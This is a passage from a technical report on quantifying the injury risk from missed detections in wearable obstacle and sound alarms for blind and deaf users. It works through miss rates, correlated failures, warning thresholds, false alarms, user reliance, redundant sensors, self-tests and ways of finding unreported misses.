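H = N × m × c × i

H is the number of harmful events per year, N the number of encounters per year, m the miss rate, c the chance that nothing else prevents contact after a miss, and i the chance that contact causes an injury. For a night-time seizure alarm, c would be the chance that no caregiver notices a seizure the alarm missed. Each probability applies only to cases in which the previous event occurred. A thin branch may be hard for both the camera and the user to detect, so c may be higher for missed branches than for branches in general.

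### A worked case: obstacles at head height

For example, a blind person might walk with a cane and wear a camera that warns of branches, signs and other obstacles at head height. Each obstacle that the person would hit if they kept walking straight counts as an encounter.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year, N | 2 | 10 | 50 | Assumed |
| Miss rate, m | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Assumed test with 10 misses in 100 encounters, and its 95% limits |
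| Chance that nothing else prevents contact, c | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Low and central values from experiments, high value assumed |
| Chance of injury on contact, i | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | High value from a survey, others assumed |

The central values give 10 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or one injury in 20 years.

The low value for c comes from a trial described in Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021). In the trial, 31 blind and visually impaired people wore a chest camera and two vibrating wristbands at home for about a month. At random times the device switched to a silent mode, in which it detected hazards but didn't warn the wearer, who was then in the same position as after a miss. Shaw's *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired* gives a median of 13.8 contacts per 100 hazards per hour in silent mode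 and 9.3 in active mode. Treating 13.8 as a 14 per cent chance of contact is an approximation, because the published unit also divides by time. The trial also covered all kinds of hazard, including those that a cane finds easily.

Obstacles at head height are harder to avoid than those at ground level. In *The Flexible Action System*, an experiment on walking without vision, the mean collision rate was 0.52 at head height and 0.23 at ground level. These figures are averages across several ways of finding the obstacle, so the rate with a cane alone could be higher. The assumed upper value is therefore 0.80.

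The upper value for i comes from *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step* (Manduchi and Kurniawan, 2010), a survey of 307 blind and legally blind people. Of the head-level accidents they reported, 23 per cent had medical consequences, such as stitches or broken teeth. People probably forget light knocks sooner than injuries, so the true share is likely to be lower.

H ranges from 0.0003 with every input at its lowest value to 1.7 with every input at its highest, but both extremes are unlikely. If the inputs vary independently and each range covers the middle 90 per cent of a lognormal distribution, the middle 90 per cent of the distribution for H runs from 0.002 to 0.21, or from one injury in about 460 years to one every five years.

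| Input varied, with the others at their central values | Injuries per year | Share of the variance of log H |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 0.010–0.250 | 49% |
| Chance of injury on contact | 0.010–0.115 | 28% |
| Chance that nothing else prevents contact | 0.014–0.080 | 14% |
| Miss rate | 0.025–0.090 | 8% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of encounters, so more testing of the detector would barely narrow the range. Developers would learn more by asking users how often they hit their heads without a device. That number is N × c, so one answer replaces two poorly known inputs. For someone who has such an accident once a month, H is 12 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.12, and for someone who has one a year it is 0.01. In the survey, 13 per cent of respondents had head-level accidents at least once a month.

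Hours of travel are a poor basis for estimating harm from a miss rate. Manduchi and Kurniawan found no significant correlation between how often people went out alone and how often they hit their heads. Frequent travellers may be more skilled or keep to routes they know.

### How far ahead the device must detect the obstacle

A detection prevents contact only if the user still has room to react. The distance needed is

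d = v × (t_device + t_user) + s

where v is the walking speed, t_device the delay before the warning, t_user the time the user takes to react and s the distance needed to stop. The smart cane's mean delay of 330 milliseconds uses up 0.33 × 1.2 = 0.40 metres at 1.2 metres per second. If the user takes one second to react and 0.4 metres to stop (both assumed), d is 2.0 metres.

Delays differ widely between aids. The survey by Zandi and colleagues includes an obstacle detector on a Raspberry Pi 4B that takes 85 milliseconds per picture, in which time the user walks 0.10 metres, and another smart cane that takes 4.82 seconds, in which time the user walks 5.8 metres. The slower cane classified 88 per cent of outdoor scenes correctly, but most of its results would come after the user had reached the obstacle.

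Akarma and colleagues set their cane's fallback vibration to start about 80 centimetres from an obstacle when detection is uncertain. A user walking at 1.2 metres per second covers that distance in 0.67 seconds. Under the assumptions above, the user needs 1.6 metres to stop even if the vibration starts instantly, so this warning could reduce the force of a collision but would seldom prevent it.

### From pictures to encounters

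The distance the user needs to react also determines how many pictures are useful. Suppose the network can recognise a branch from 4.4 metres away and the user needs the last 2.0 metres to react. That leaves 2.4 metres, or two seconds of walking. At 2.5 pictures per second, the device has five chances to detect the branch in time.

As with the street obstacles on a smartphone, the miss rate per encounter depends on whether the failures are independent. If the detector has a 0.2 probability of missing the branch in each picture and the failures are independent, it misses the branch in all five pictures with probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032. But if a single cause, such as low sun behind the branch, makes all five pictures fail together, that probability is 0.2. The two estimates of harm differ by a factor of 625. For a developer who knows only the per-picture rate, the largest source of uncertainty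 in H is therefore the conversion to a per-encounter rate, and no longer the number of encounters.

A simple model lies between the extremes. Let q be the share of encounters in which a common cause defeats every picture, and r the independent miss probability in the rest:

m = q + (1 − q) × r^5

To keep the per-picture miss rate at 0.2, r must equal (0.2 − q)/(1 − q). With q = 0.01, r is 0.192 and m is 0.0103, which is 32 times the figure for independent misses. A cause that accounts for only one in twenty missed pictures thus accounts for nearly all missed encounters. Testers should therefore look for encounters with no detections and find out what they have in common.

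If the software requires two detections before it warns, the device also gives no warning when only one of the five pictures produces a detection. Assuming the misses are independent, the miss rate then rises to 0.2^5 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4 = 0.0067.

Real failures cluster. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) placed simulated robots in recorded street scenes and checked whether a camera system would stop a robot when a pedestrian came within half a metre. In one scene, sampled 2.5 times a second, the system failed to stop the robot in 57 per cent of the dangerous samples. It never stopped the robot in 806 of 1,778 dangerous events, or 45 per cent. The events lasted 2.8 samples on average. If they had all been that long and the failures independent, the system would have missed about 20 per cent of them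 entirely. Some of the gap comes from very short events, which gave the system only one chance to stop the robot. Any stop during an event counted as a success, so the 45 per cent excludes events in which the stop came too late.

### Which obstacles deserve a warning

A device that detects every object still needs a rule for choosing which ones to mention. NOA, a shoulder-worn aid with three depth cameras, warns of objects within a set distance, including a wall the user is walking alongside. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (Tourki, Prevel and colleagues, 2025) compares this rule with two others. Two of the researchers work for NOA's manufacturer. The first alternative, a time-to-contact rule, extends the paths of user and object in straight lines and warns if they will soon come close. The second, a collision-risk model borrowed from driver assistance,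 does the same but treats each future position as a bell curve that widens with time.

The model calculates the overlap of the two curves at each future moment. If both positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the overlap along one dimension is 0.56 per metre when the predicted positions coincide, 0.21 when they are one metre apart and 0.01 when they are two metres apart. The model then adds up the overlaps over time, giving later moments less weight because the user may still avoid the collision. With an assumed escape rate of 0.5 per second, a collision three seconds ahead has 22 per cent (e^(−1.5)) of the weight of an immediate one.

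To judge the rules, Tourki and colleagues interviewed users and mobility trainers and defined an ideal warning. It starts at least three seconds before an object comes within one metre of the user, which for a fixed obstacle straight ahead means 4.6 metres away at the walking speed used here. On recordings from pavements, stations and a campus, the risk model scored 67 per cent and the other two rules 51 per cent. The score is

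TP / (TP + FP + FN)

counted for each object in each frame. A score of 67 per cent could mean that a third of the required warnings were missing and none were false, or that none were missing and a third of all warnings were false. It therefore cannot serve as the miss rate in the calculation of harm.

The risk model's advantage also depended on steady input. NOA's depth measurements are noisy, so objects seemed to jump about, split or swap identities. Before the researchers added filters to stabilise the tracks and warnings, the risk model scored 21 per cent and the distance rule 28 per cent. They also tuned each rule for its best performance, so all the scores may be somewhat lower on new recordings. NOA finds obstacles by grouping depth points, so the comparison is evidence about warning rules, not compressed networks.

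Taiwo and Ekechi separated the errors of such a rule from those of the detector by running the rule once on hand-marked positions and once on the camera's estimates. They compared a rule that uses the full distance on the ground with one that uses only the sideways distance. The sideways distance can never exceed the full distance, so with accurate positions the sideways rule missed no danger. But only 19 per cent of its stops were necessary, because it also stopped for people far ahead.

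| Rule, using the camera's estimates | Dangerous samples missed | Stops that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Full distance | 57% | 65% |
| Sideways distance only | 39% | 17% |

Of the 57 per cent, 33 points came from people for whom the system had no position estimate and 24 from people it had put in the wrong place. Changing the rule reduced the misses but caused many needless stops, while a better detector could have reduced both. The percentages do not apply to a wearable, because the cameras looked down on the street from above and the detector was not compressed, but developers can use the same method. They can run a wearable's warning rule on hand-labelled hazards and then on the compressed model's output to see how much of the miss rate would remain with a perfect detector.

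### The price of fewer misses

A developer can lower the miss rate used in the calculation by lowering the alarm threshold, but the extra false alarms may make the device unusable. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, used 56 microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden behind the corner of a junction. Their system detected 88 per cent of the approaching vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. It also gave 107 false alarms per hour of hazard-free recording. This rate is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 19 to 214) because the hazard-free recordings last only about six minutes and contain some 11 alarms.

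Few people would keep wearing a device that vibrated for no reason every 34 seconds, but a deaf pedestrian might accept that rate if the device listened only at blind junctions. Five minutes a day at such junctions would mean about nine false alarms, or fewer than two at the lower end of the interval. However, the false-alarm rate was measured from a stationary car. When the car moved, the same setting detected only 29 per cent of vehicles, and a walking person's microphones would also pick up noise from movement.

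Another setting of the same system detected 93 per cent of vehicles with 262 false alarms per hour. Assuming ten hidden vehicles approach each hour, this setting detects half a vehicle more per hour on average and gives 155 more false alarms, or 310 for each additional detection. It is worth choosing only if one miss is at least as bad as 310 false alarms.

Such a cost ratio also leads to the threshold that Taylor and colleagues proposed for road images. Let p be the probability that a detection is a real hazard, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_m, and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f. The warning is cheaper if

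p > 1/(1 + λ), where λ = C_m / C_f

The harm attributed to a miss should include only harm that a warning would have prevented. In the head-height example, a miss leads to 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 injuries on average. Warnings reduced contacts by 37 per cent in the home trial, so a warning would prevent about 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.0185 injuries. If one false alarm in 10,000 causes an equally serious injury, for instance because the user steps aside into a kerb, λ is 185 and the device should warn whenever p exceeds about 0.5 per cent. Near that threshold, about 185 of every 186 warnings would be false.

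Users would not tolerate this, because each false alarm does more harm as false alarms become more frequent. One needless vibration is a nuisance, but the hundredth in a day may lead the user to switch the device off, and then it gives no warnings at all. Suppose a user keeps a device on for 90 per cent of walking time when it gives one false alarm per hour, but for only 40 per cent when it gives ten. A recall of 0.80 at the lower rate gives warnings in 72 per cent of encounters, while a recall of 0.95 at the higher rate gives them in 38 per cent. Developers therefore need to use trials with wearers to set a limit on false alarms per hour, and can use the cost ratio only within that limit.

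The rule also requires p to be a real probability, which a network's raw score usually is not. Xu and Sankar converted their scores using recordings with known outcomes, which cut the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency from 17 percentage points to 3. Like the alarm threshold, this conversion has to use scores from the deployed model.

### Comparing the device with no device

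The product N × m × c × i covers only the harm that follows a miss. People also walk into obstacles after a correct warning, because they misjudge the direction or react too late. A fuller estimate, which also includes harm from false alarms, is

H_total = N × [m × c + (1 − m) × c_w] × i + F × a

where c_w is the chance of contact despite a warning, F the number of false alarms per year and a the chance that one causes an injury. Without a device, the estimate is N × c × i, which is 0.50 injuries per year for the central values.

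If a warning cuts the chance of contact by 37 per cent, as in the home trial, c_w is 0.63 × 0.50 = 0.315. With the device, the bracket is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.315 = 0.334, which gives 0.33 injuries per year before counting false alarms. Only 0.05 injuries per year follow a miss. If compression doubled the miss rate to 20 per cent, the total would rise only to 0.35. The added harm from a lost detection depends heavily on how well people can act on the warnings. If every warning prevented contact, doubling the miss rate would also double the injuries, from 0.05 to 0.10 per year.

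False alarms can cause enough injuries to cancel the device's benefit. If a user walks two hours a day and one in 10,000 false alarms causes an injury, one false alarm per hour of walking adds 0.07 injuries per year. At about 2.3 false alarms per hour, the device would cause as much harm as it prevents. The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it for wearables. Shaw reports eight minor adverse events and no serious ones in 368 hours of walking in the home trial. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 0.8 per 100 hours, or about six per year for this user.

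The 37 per cent figure measures the benefit of a warning. The trial could not show how many hazards the device missed, because the reviewers examined only hazards that the device had flagged (Pundlik, Baliutaviciute and colleagues, 2020, *Data Acquisition, Processing, and Reduction for Home-Use Trial*). The trial also compared warnings with silence from a device that people wore throughout. If wearing it made them less careful, they would have had more contacts in silent mode than with no device, and the 37 per cent would exaggerate the benefit. Participants knew that the device might fail to warn them, which should have limited this effect.

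Tests on prepared courses can give more favourable results than daily use. In *Low-Cost Ultrasonic Range Improvements for an Assistive Device*, 20 blind cane users averaged 4.5 collisions without an ultrasonic aid and fewer than one with it, a reduction of more than three quarters. The course cannot explain the whole gap between these results and those from daily life, because the aids also differ. Even so, an estimate of yearly harm should start from daily-life results where they exist.

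#### When the device changes what people do

All these comparisons assume that N stays the same. A user who feels safer may go out more often, try new routes or walk faster. With the central values, the device cuts injuries per encounter by a third, so the user could meet 50 per cent more obstacles before yearly injuries exceeded the number without a device. If the device also gives one false alarm per hour, this margin shrinks to about 28 per cent.

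Walking faster also raises the miss rate. At 1.5 metres per second instead of 1.2, the user needs 2.4 metres to react and stop, even if the stopping distance stays the same. That leaves two metres of the detection range, and the camera takes a picture every 60 centimetres, so the device has three or four chances instead of five. With three independent chances, the miss rate is 0.2^3 = 0.008, which is 25 times the rate with five.

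There is little evidence on how much wearers change their behaviour. *Evaluation of a portable collision warning device* (2015) tested an earlier version of the chest camera with 25 people who had lost part of their field of vision. They walked a 41-metre course with 46 fixed obstacles, with and without the device. According to Today's Medical Developments, the device reduced collisions by about 37 per cent and walking speed barely changed. But participants could not choose a new route on a fixed course. The home trial could not detect such a change either, because it counted contacts per hazard and switched modes without telling the wearer. A study of changed exposure would have to record trips, distances and all contacts for some months before and after people receive the device.

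More trips are also a benefit, even if they bring more injuries. In the survey by Manduchi and Kurniawan, about a quarter of head-level accidents reduced people's confidence in travelling alone. Some people then avoided certain areas or went out only with a sighted companion. A person who stops going out has no encounters and an H of zero, so developers should report injuries per year, injuries per trip and the number of trips.

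## What changes when the user cannot perceive the hazard?

When users cannot perceive a hazard, developers cannot assume that they will correct the detector's mistakes. A driver may still see a stopped lorry and brake even if the car's collision-warning system fails to detect it. But if a blind walker's aid fails to detect a branch, it gives no warning, and the walker cannot tell this silence from that of a clear path or a dead battery.

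Users cannot report most of these mistakes either. With the central values of the harm estimate, 100 missed obstacles at head height lead to 50 contacts and five injuries, and the user never learns of the other 50 misses. Similarly, deaf people can count only the missed sounds they find out about later, so surveys could understate how often they miss sounds. In a survey of 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people by Wu and colleagues, 71 per cent said they missed sounds more than once a day at home, and 68 per cent said they did so while on the move.

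Meanwhile, each uneventful walk may increase the user's trust in the device, although silence is weak evidence that it works. Suppose a user meets ten obstacles at head height a year, and a working aid warns of nine of them and gives no false alarms. The aid then has a 47 per cent chance (e^(−0.75)) of staying silent for a month, while a dead one is certain to. If the user was 95 per cent sure at the start that the aid worked, the confidence after a silent month should be

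0.95 × 0.47 / (0.95 × 0.47 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.90

So the silent month should have slightly lowered the user's trust. False alarms would make a dead device easier to notice. If a working aid gave one false alarm per hour of walking on average, it would stay silent through five hours of walking less than 1 per cent of the time.

Even through collisions, users are slow to discover that a detector is poor. If half of all misses lead to a collision, a user whose aid misses 10 per cent of obstacles has an 88 per cent chance of going three months without a collision caused by a miss. If the aid misses half of all obstacles, that chance is still 54 per cent.

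### Other ways to notice a hazard

Blind and deaf people use canes, hearing, vibration, memory and help from others as well as devices, and they often know their surroundings well. Zandi and colleagues describe how blind walkers use the sound of parallel traffic and echoes from nearby objects, including objects outside any camera's view. In *The Flexible Action System*, people walking without vision collided with an obstacle in 18 per cent of trials when they combined a cane with echolocation (making clicks and listening for the echoes). The published averages imply a rate of about 47 per cent for the other two methods tested.

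Other pedestrians may also help prevent collisions. In *A Wearable Assistive Device for Blind Pedestrians Using Real-Time Object Detection*, three people avoided every obstacle in 45 trials of the simplest situation, but had eight collisions in a harder one where the obstacle moved towards them. The developers say pedestrians usually notice a blind person and step aside, but they did not measure this.

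*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people about how they check apps that describe pictures or read text aloud. They shook tins, felt packaging, compared apps and asked sighted people. One participant rang an office extension that an app had read out and reached a school counsellor instead of his own phone. Many first tried an app on things they already knew, and avoided using it where an error would be hard to detect. Some thought confidence ratings would save time, while others expected them to interrupt their work.

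Users can make these checks only if the device gives them an answer and they have enough time to check it. A walker who hears no warning about a branch has nothing to check. At 1.2 metres per second, someone 4.4 metres from the branch will reach it in less than four seconds.

### Do blind users notice AI errors?

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 blind people a phone app that named 15 groceries, some of which felt alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Each participant photographed every item twice, heard a label each time and judged whether it was right. The labels were correct 76 per cent of the time. Participants caught about half of the wrong labels and did no better in the second round.

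Participants were certain or very certain in 84 per cent of the cases where they accepted a wrong label and 90 per cent where they accepted a correct one, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether the app was right. Eight of the 12 nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. The study was small and used similar products, which made the task difficult, but participants were also asked to look for errors, which they may do less carefully in everyday use. For 9 of 20 combinations of participant and app already in use, the participant reported never checking the output.

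Showing people where AI descriptions of an image disagree can make them more sceptical. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people, who received, for each picture, a single AI description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of how the nine differed.

| Presentation | Claims per picture identified as unreliable | Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 |
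|---|---|---|
| Single description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions contain more claims, and therefore more errors, than one, so the counts do not show that participants caught a larger share of the errors. Users also cannot find an error by comparing models if every model makes it. Participants had up to four minutes per picture, far longer than a person has while walking.

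There is less evidence on how trust develops over months of use. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is. *Touvigation* (2026), which describes a system that guides blind people to objects indoors, calls for long field studies of how users adjust their confidence in such a system.

### Reliance and alarm fatigue

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to believe that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. Researchers distinguish this from compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm does sound. A blind walker can often recognise a false alarm because the cane touches nothing, but a missed hazard goes unnoticed if it causes no harm. Experience can therefore teach the user to doubt alarms but still assume the path is clear when none sounds.

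Most controlled evidence comes from sighted people who supervise machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that operators monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one experiment, people using automation found fewer errors than people working without it, even when the automation was unreliable. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found signs of over-reliance on computer marks that highlight possible tumours. People who searched each image themselves before seeing the marks missed 21 per cent of the tumours, while people in a separate experiment who could call up the marks as they searched missed 32 per cent. A blind walker cannot search the scene by eye first, but can keep using the cane as they would without the device.

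False alarms may reduce compliance. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid misses, and that people respond more slowly or less often because so many alarms are false. But driving experiments have had conflicting results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored warning sounds at both high and low reliability once the experiment included false alarms. Some earlier studies found that drivers responded more to reliable systems, and others found little difference. In one of these earlier studies, false alarms even helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

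*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and studies in which more than 80 per cent of alarms needed no action. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. Training helps only partly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 46.9 per cent of alarms after the hospital introduced a manual, up from 38.9 per cent.

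The hospital figures cannot be used to predict how often a wearer would ignore an alarm. Nurses can look at the patient, have many other duties and, unlike a wearer, are not themselves at risk.

### Can a warning device remain a supplement?

Developers often present warning devices as supplements to the cane or to other people's help. If users behave exactly as before, a missed hazard leaves them no worse off than without the device. But users may start to rely on the device whatever the instructions say, and sweep the cane less carefully or stop listening for traffic.

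How much this matters depends on how well the user would avoid obstacles without an aid. Suppose an aid misses 10 per cent of obstacles, and its warnings reduce the chance of contact by 37 per cent, as in the home trial of the chest camera. Without the aid, the user touches half of the obstacles at head height and an assumed tenth of those on the ground, because the user finds the rest with the cane.

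| Contacts per 100 obstacles | Head height | Ground level |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 50 | 10 |
| With device, behaviour unchanged | 33 | 7 |
| With device, user touches every missed obstacle | 38 | 16 |

A user who relies completely on the aid still gets some benefit at head height, but at ground level is worse off than with the cane alone. This favours limiting an aid to hazards that the cane does not find. Even at head height, a completely reliant user gets no overall benefit if the aid is not working for about 19 per cent of walking time.

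In *Navigating Independence* (2026), about a third of totally blind respondents used no digital navigation aid, and only 6 of the 32 people who did use one said its feedback was sufficient. The people who keep using an aid may be those who trust it most, so developers need to study reliance among long-term users.

### A second channel

An independent channel is a second means of detection that does not share the first one's causes of failure. If a camera and a range sensor each miss 10 per cent of obstacles independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent. But, as with successive pictures of one branch, a common cause weakens this. If it defeats both sensors in a share q of encounters, the share that both miss is

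q + (1 − q) × r², where r = (0.10 − q) / (1 − q)

Here r is each sensor's miss rate in the remaining encounters.

| Encounters in which a common cause defeats both | Encounters missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

A third sensor with the same weakness would help little. If that weakness made all the sensors miss the hazard together in 2 per cent of encounters, adding the third would lower the joint miss rate only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent.

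Common-cause failures typically come from a flat battery, a frozen computer or a sleeve that covers both sensors. Akarma and colleagues run the smart cane's range sensor and network as separate programs, so the vibration can continue while the network restarts. A failure of the shared computer, battery or sensor mount can still disable both.

Sensors can also fail together because the same obstacles are hard for each of them to detect. Suppose a tenth of obstacles are thin branches, and each of two sensors misses 55 per cent of the branches and 5 per cent of everything else. Each sensor then misses 10 per cent of obstacles overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of obstacle, both sensors miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.3 per cent of obstacles, over three times the 1 per cent expected if their misses were fully independent. Testers should therefore run both sensors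 in the same encounters and count how often both miss.

Xu and Sankar used sound to support a car's cameras. When they degraded the camera view, their measure of hazard awareness stayed above 0.87 with sound but fell to 0.03 with vision alone. They warn that heavy rain can dirty the lens and drown out engine noise at the same time, so the two channels are only approximately independent.

If the device warns whenever either sensor detects something, it gives the false alarms of both. If it warns only when both detect something, it gives fewer false alarms, but two independent sensors that each miss 10 per cent of hazards would together miss 19 per cent. An ordinary cane adds no electronic false alarms and needs no battery, so it is a good independent channel near the ground.

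### Signs that the device is working

A device can tick quietly or vibrate briefly at regular intervals to show that it is on. What this proves depends on which part of the device triggers the pulse. If a simple timer drives the motor, the pulse shows only that the timer, motor and battery work. If the software allows a pulse only after the network has processed a new camera image, the pulse also shows that the camera connection and the network's program are working, but not that the network would recognise a branch.

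The user has to notice a missing pulse. With a pulse every 30 seconds, a person could walk 36 metres after a failure before the next one is due. A pulse every five seconds shortens this to six metres but means 720 vibrations an hour. A better arrangement is a watchdog, a small separate circuit that sounds an alarm if the main program stops sending it signals. It needs its own small power source, or a flat main battery will silence it too. For a seizure alarm, the unit near the caregiver can sound an alarm when it loses contact with the wearable.

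Low-battery warnings protect the user from a predictable failure if they come early enough for the user to get home. If the smart cane's 5,000 milliampere-hour battery supplies 3.7 volts, the final 10 per cent of its charge can run the cane for about 40 minutes at the peak power of 2.8 watts. An old or cold battery may run out sooner than the software's estimate.

Software can detect a covered camera by comparing sensors. If a motion sensor registers walking but the picture has not changed for several seconds, something is probably blocking the lens. This check may miss a smear or a raindrop, because the rest of the picture still changes. To detect a covered microphone, the software can look for unusually low background noise, although a quiet room may produce the same reading.

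### Self-tests with known inputs

A device can run stored pictures or sounds through its network and compare the scores with the correct ones. This catches damaged weights and many faulty software updates. As in a replay test before release, the inputs should include borderline examples and enter the processing pipeline before resizing and rescaling. Even a perfect result does not show that the lens is clean or that the network will detect a hazard unlike the stored examples.

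Physical tests cover more of the chain from sensor to alert. A siren detector with a loudspeaker can play a test sound and check whether its microphone picks it up. A blind user can hold a hand in front of the range sensor and feel for the vibration, which also tests the motor. Neither test shows whether the device can detect a siren over traffic noise or a branch against a hedge.

The interval between tests determines how long a fault can stay hidden. If a detectable fault occurs on average once in M hours of use, the device is tested every T hours and the user repairs any fault at once, the average share of time with a hidden fault is roughly

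T / (2M)

If the device fails once every 1,000 hours of use, testing it every two hours leaves the user with a dead device 0.1 per cent of the time. Testing it every 60 hours, about once a month for someone who walks two hours a day, raises that to 3 per cent. Faults that the test cannot detect remain until something else reveals them.

### Unfamiliar input and the "cannot tell" signal

Hong and Kacorri's grocery app answered "Don't know" if its highest score was below 0.4 or its entropy was above 2.0. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its scores:

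entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the score for each label. If the app gives one product 0.45 and spreads the other 0.55 evenly over 14 products, the entropy is 2.1 with natural logarithms, so the app gives no label. If it gives three products 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.1 and the app names the first. The filter was far from complete, since 24 per cent of the labels that passed it were wrong.

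This rule does not suit a detector that normally stays silent. An empty path should produce low hazard scores, but a scene unlike anything in the training data may also produce them. A separate monitor can compare brightness, blur or the network's internal values with those from familiar recordings. Developers have to set the monitor's limits using the deployed model, just as they must for the alarm threshold.

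Such a monitor will produce false alarms of its own. Suppose unfamiliar conditions make up 2 per cent of walking time, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of familiar conditions. In 100 minutes of walking, it flags 1.8 minutes correctly and 4.9 wrongly. It can also miss an unusual obstacle in an otherwise familiar street.

When the monitor finds a problem, the device can tell the user that it cannot judge the scene. Hu and colleagues recommend that an assistant ask for more information, suggest a safer option, pause or decline to advise when it is uncertain. In the grocery study, participants heard "Don't know" 216 times and usually tried something new, most often turning the object to show another side (119 times). A walker who gets such a message could slow down, use the cane more carefully or ask for help.

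The "cannot tell" signal should feel or sound different from a hazard warning. The device should give it only at the beginning and end of a period when it cannot tell, because repeating it throughout a night walk will soon annoy the user. If a detector misses 10 of 100 hazards and six of those misses fall within such periods, the user has been told not to rely on the detector's silence for those six, and only four misses come without any signal.

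### Finding misses that nobody reported

A device that saves recordings only when it warns will never record a miss. With the user's consent, it can also record at random times. Suppose 100 users walk two hours a day, each meets ten obstacles at head height a year, and their devices record 5 per cent of walking time. In a year, the devices would record 3,650 hours of video containing about 50 obstacles. A detector with a 10 per cent miss rate would miss about five of them.

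Watching all of it would cost over $1 million at the rate cited in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, which is more than $300 per hour for recording and analysing hospital video. The hospital researchers saved effort by taking one picture every five seconds. A walking aid would need more frequent pictures, because a walker covers six metres in five seconds and could pass a branch between two pictures.

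A larger model on a server can search the recordings first, without the wearable's limits on memory and time. It may find hazards that the compressed model missed, but two models trained on similar images may miss the same unusual hazards. People should therefore also check a random sample of the recordings in which the larger model found nothing.

Sighted observers can walk with users and note hazards outside the camera's view, but they have to intervene before an injury, and their presence may change how the user walks. Injury reports need no recording, but at five injuries per 100 missed hazards, they reveal at most five of the misses. Asking users about every knock could reveal up to 50. A device could also save the last half-minute of video when it registers a jolt or the user presses a button, though harmless misses would still go unrecorded.

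#### Estimating the misses that reviewers overlook

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many misses remain unfound. Suppose a larger model finds 50 hazards that the wearable missed, a human reviewer working separately also finds 50, and 34 are on both lists. The reviewer found 34 of the model's 50, or 68 per cent. If the reviewer also found 68 per cent of all misses, the total is

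50 × 50 / 34 = 74

The two lists together contain 66 different hazards, so about eight would remain unfound.

This estimate assumes that the model's finding a hazard does not make the reviewer more likely to find it. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones. The same counts would arise, on average, from 100 misses, half easy and half hard, if each searcher independently found 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones:

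| Hazards missed by the wearable | True number | Found by model | Found by reviewer | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

The combined estimate is too low by 26, while separate estimates for easy and hard hazards are correct. Analysts can reduce the error by estimating each kind of hazard separately, if they know which features make a hazard hard to find. No calculation can account for a hazard that neither searcher could have found, such as a branch outside the picture.

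### Privacy and energy

Recordings made to find misses may capture bystanders and their conversations, and bystanders, unlike the user, usually cannot consent. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping only a minimal log of near-misses, moments of uncertainty and user corrections. This protects privacy better than random recording but leaves out confident misses, which are the hardest to discover. Developers could limit random recording to a few volunteers, blur faces and delete clips after review. For sirens, they could store spectrograms too coarse for speech to be intelligible, but reviewers could not then hear the original sound.

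The safeguards differ widely in their energy use. A ten-picture self-test takes the smart cane's network about as long as four seconds of normal operation, so running it once an hour uses almost no extra energy. Continuous video recording or a second network would use much more. Shorter battery life also causes silent failures if the device runs out of power before the user gets home.

Many sound detectors save energy by listening only part of the time, which can also cause misses before the network receives any input. If a device listens for one second in every four, a half-second shout has a (1 + 0.5)/4 = 37.5 per cent chance of overlapping a listening period, so the device misses at least 62.5 per cent of such shouts. It would hear part of any siren that lasts longer than three seconds. Wu and colleagues' system reduces the problem by listening briefly and switching to longer listening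 when it detects a noticeable sound. They report up to 12.5 hours of operation with frequent triggers. To find these misses, testers have to play short sounds at random moments while the device follows its normal sleep schedule.

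## How is the evidence put together, and what do regulators require?

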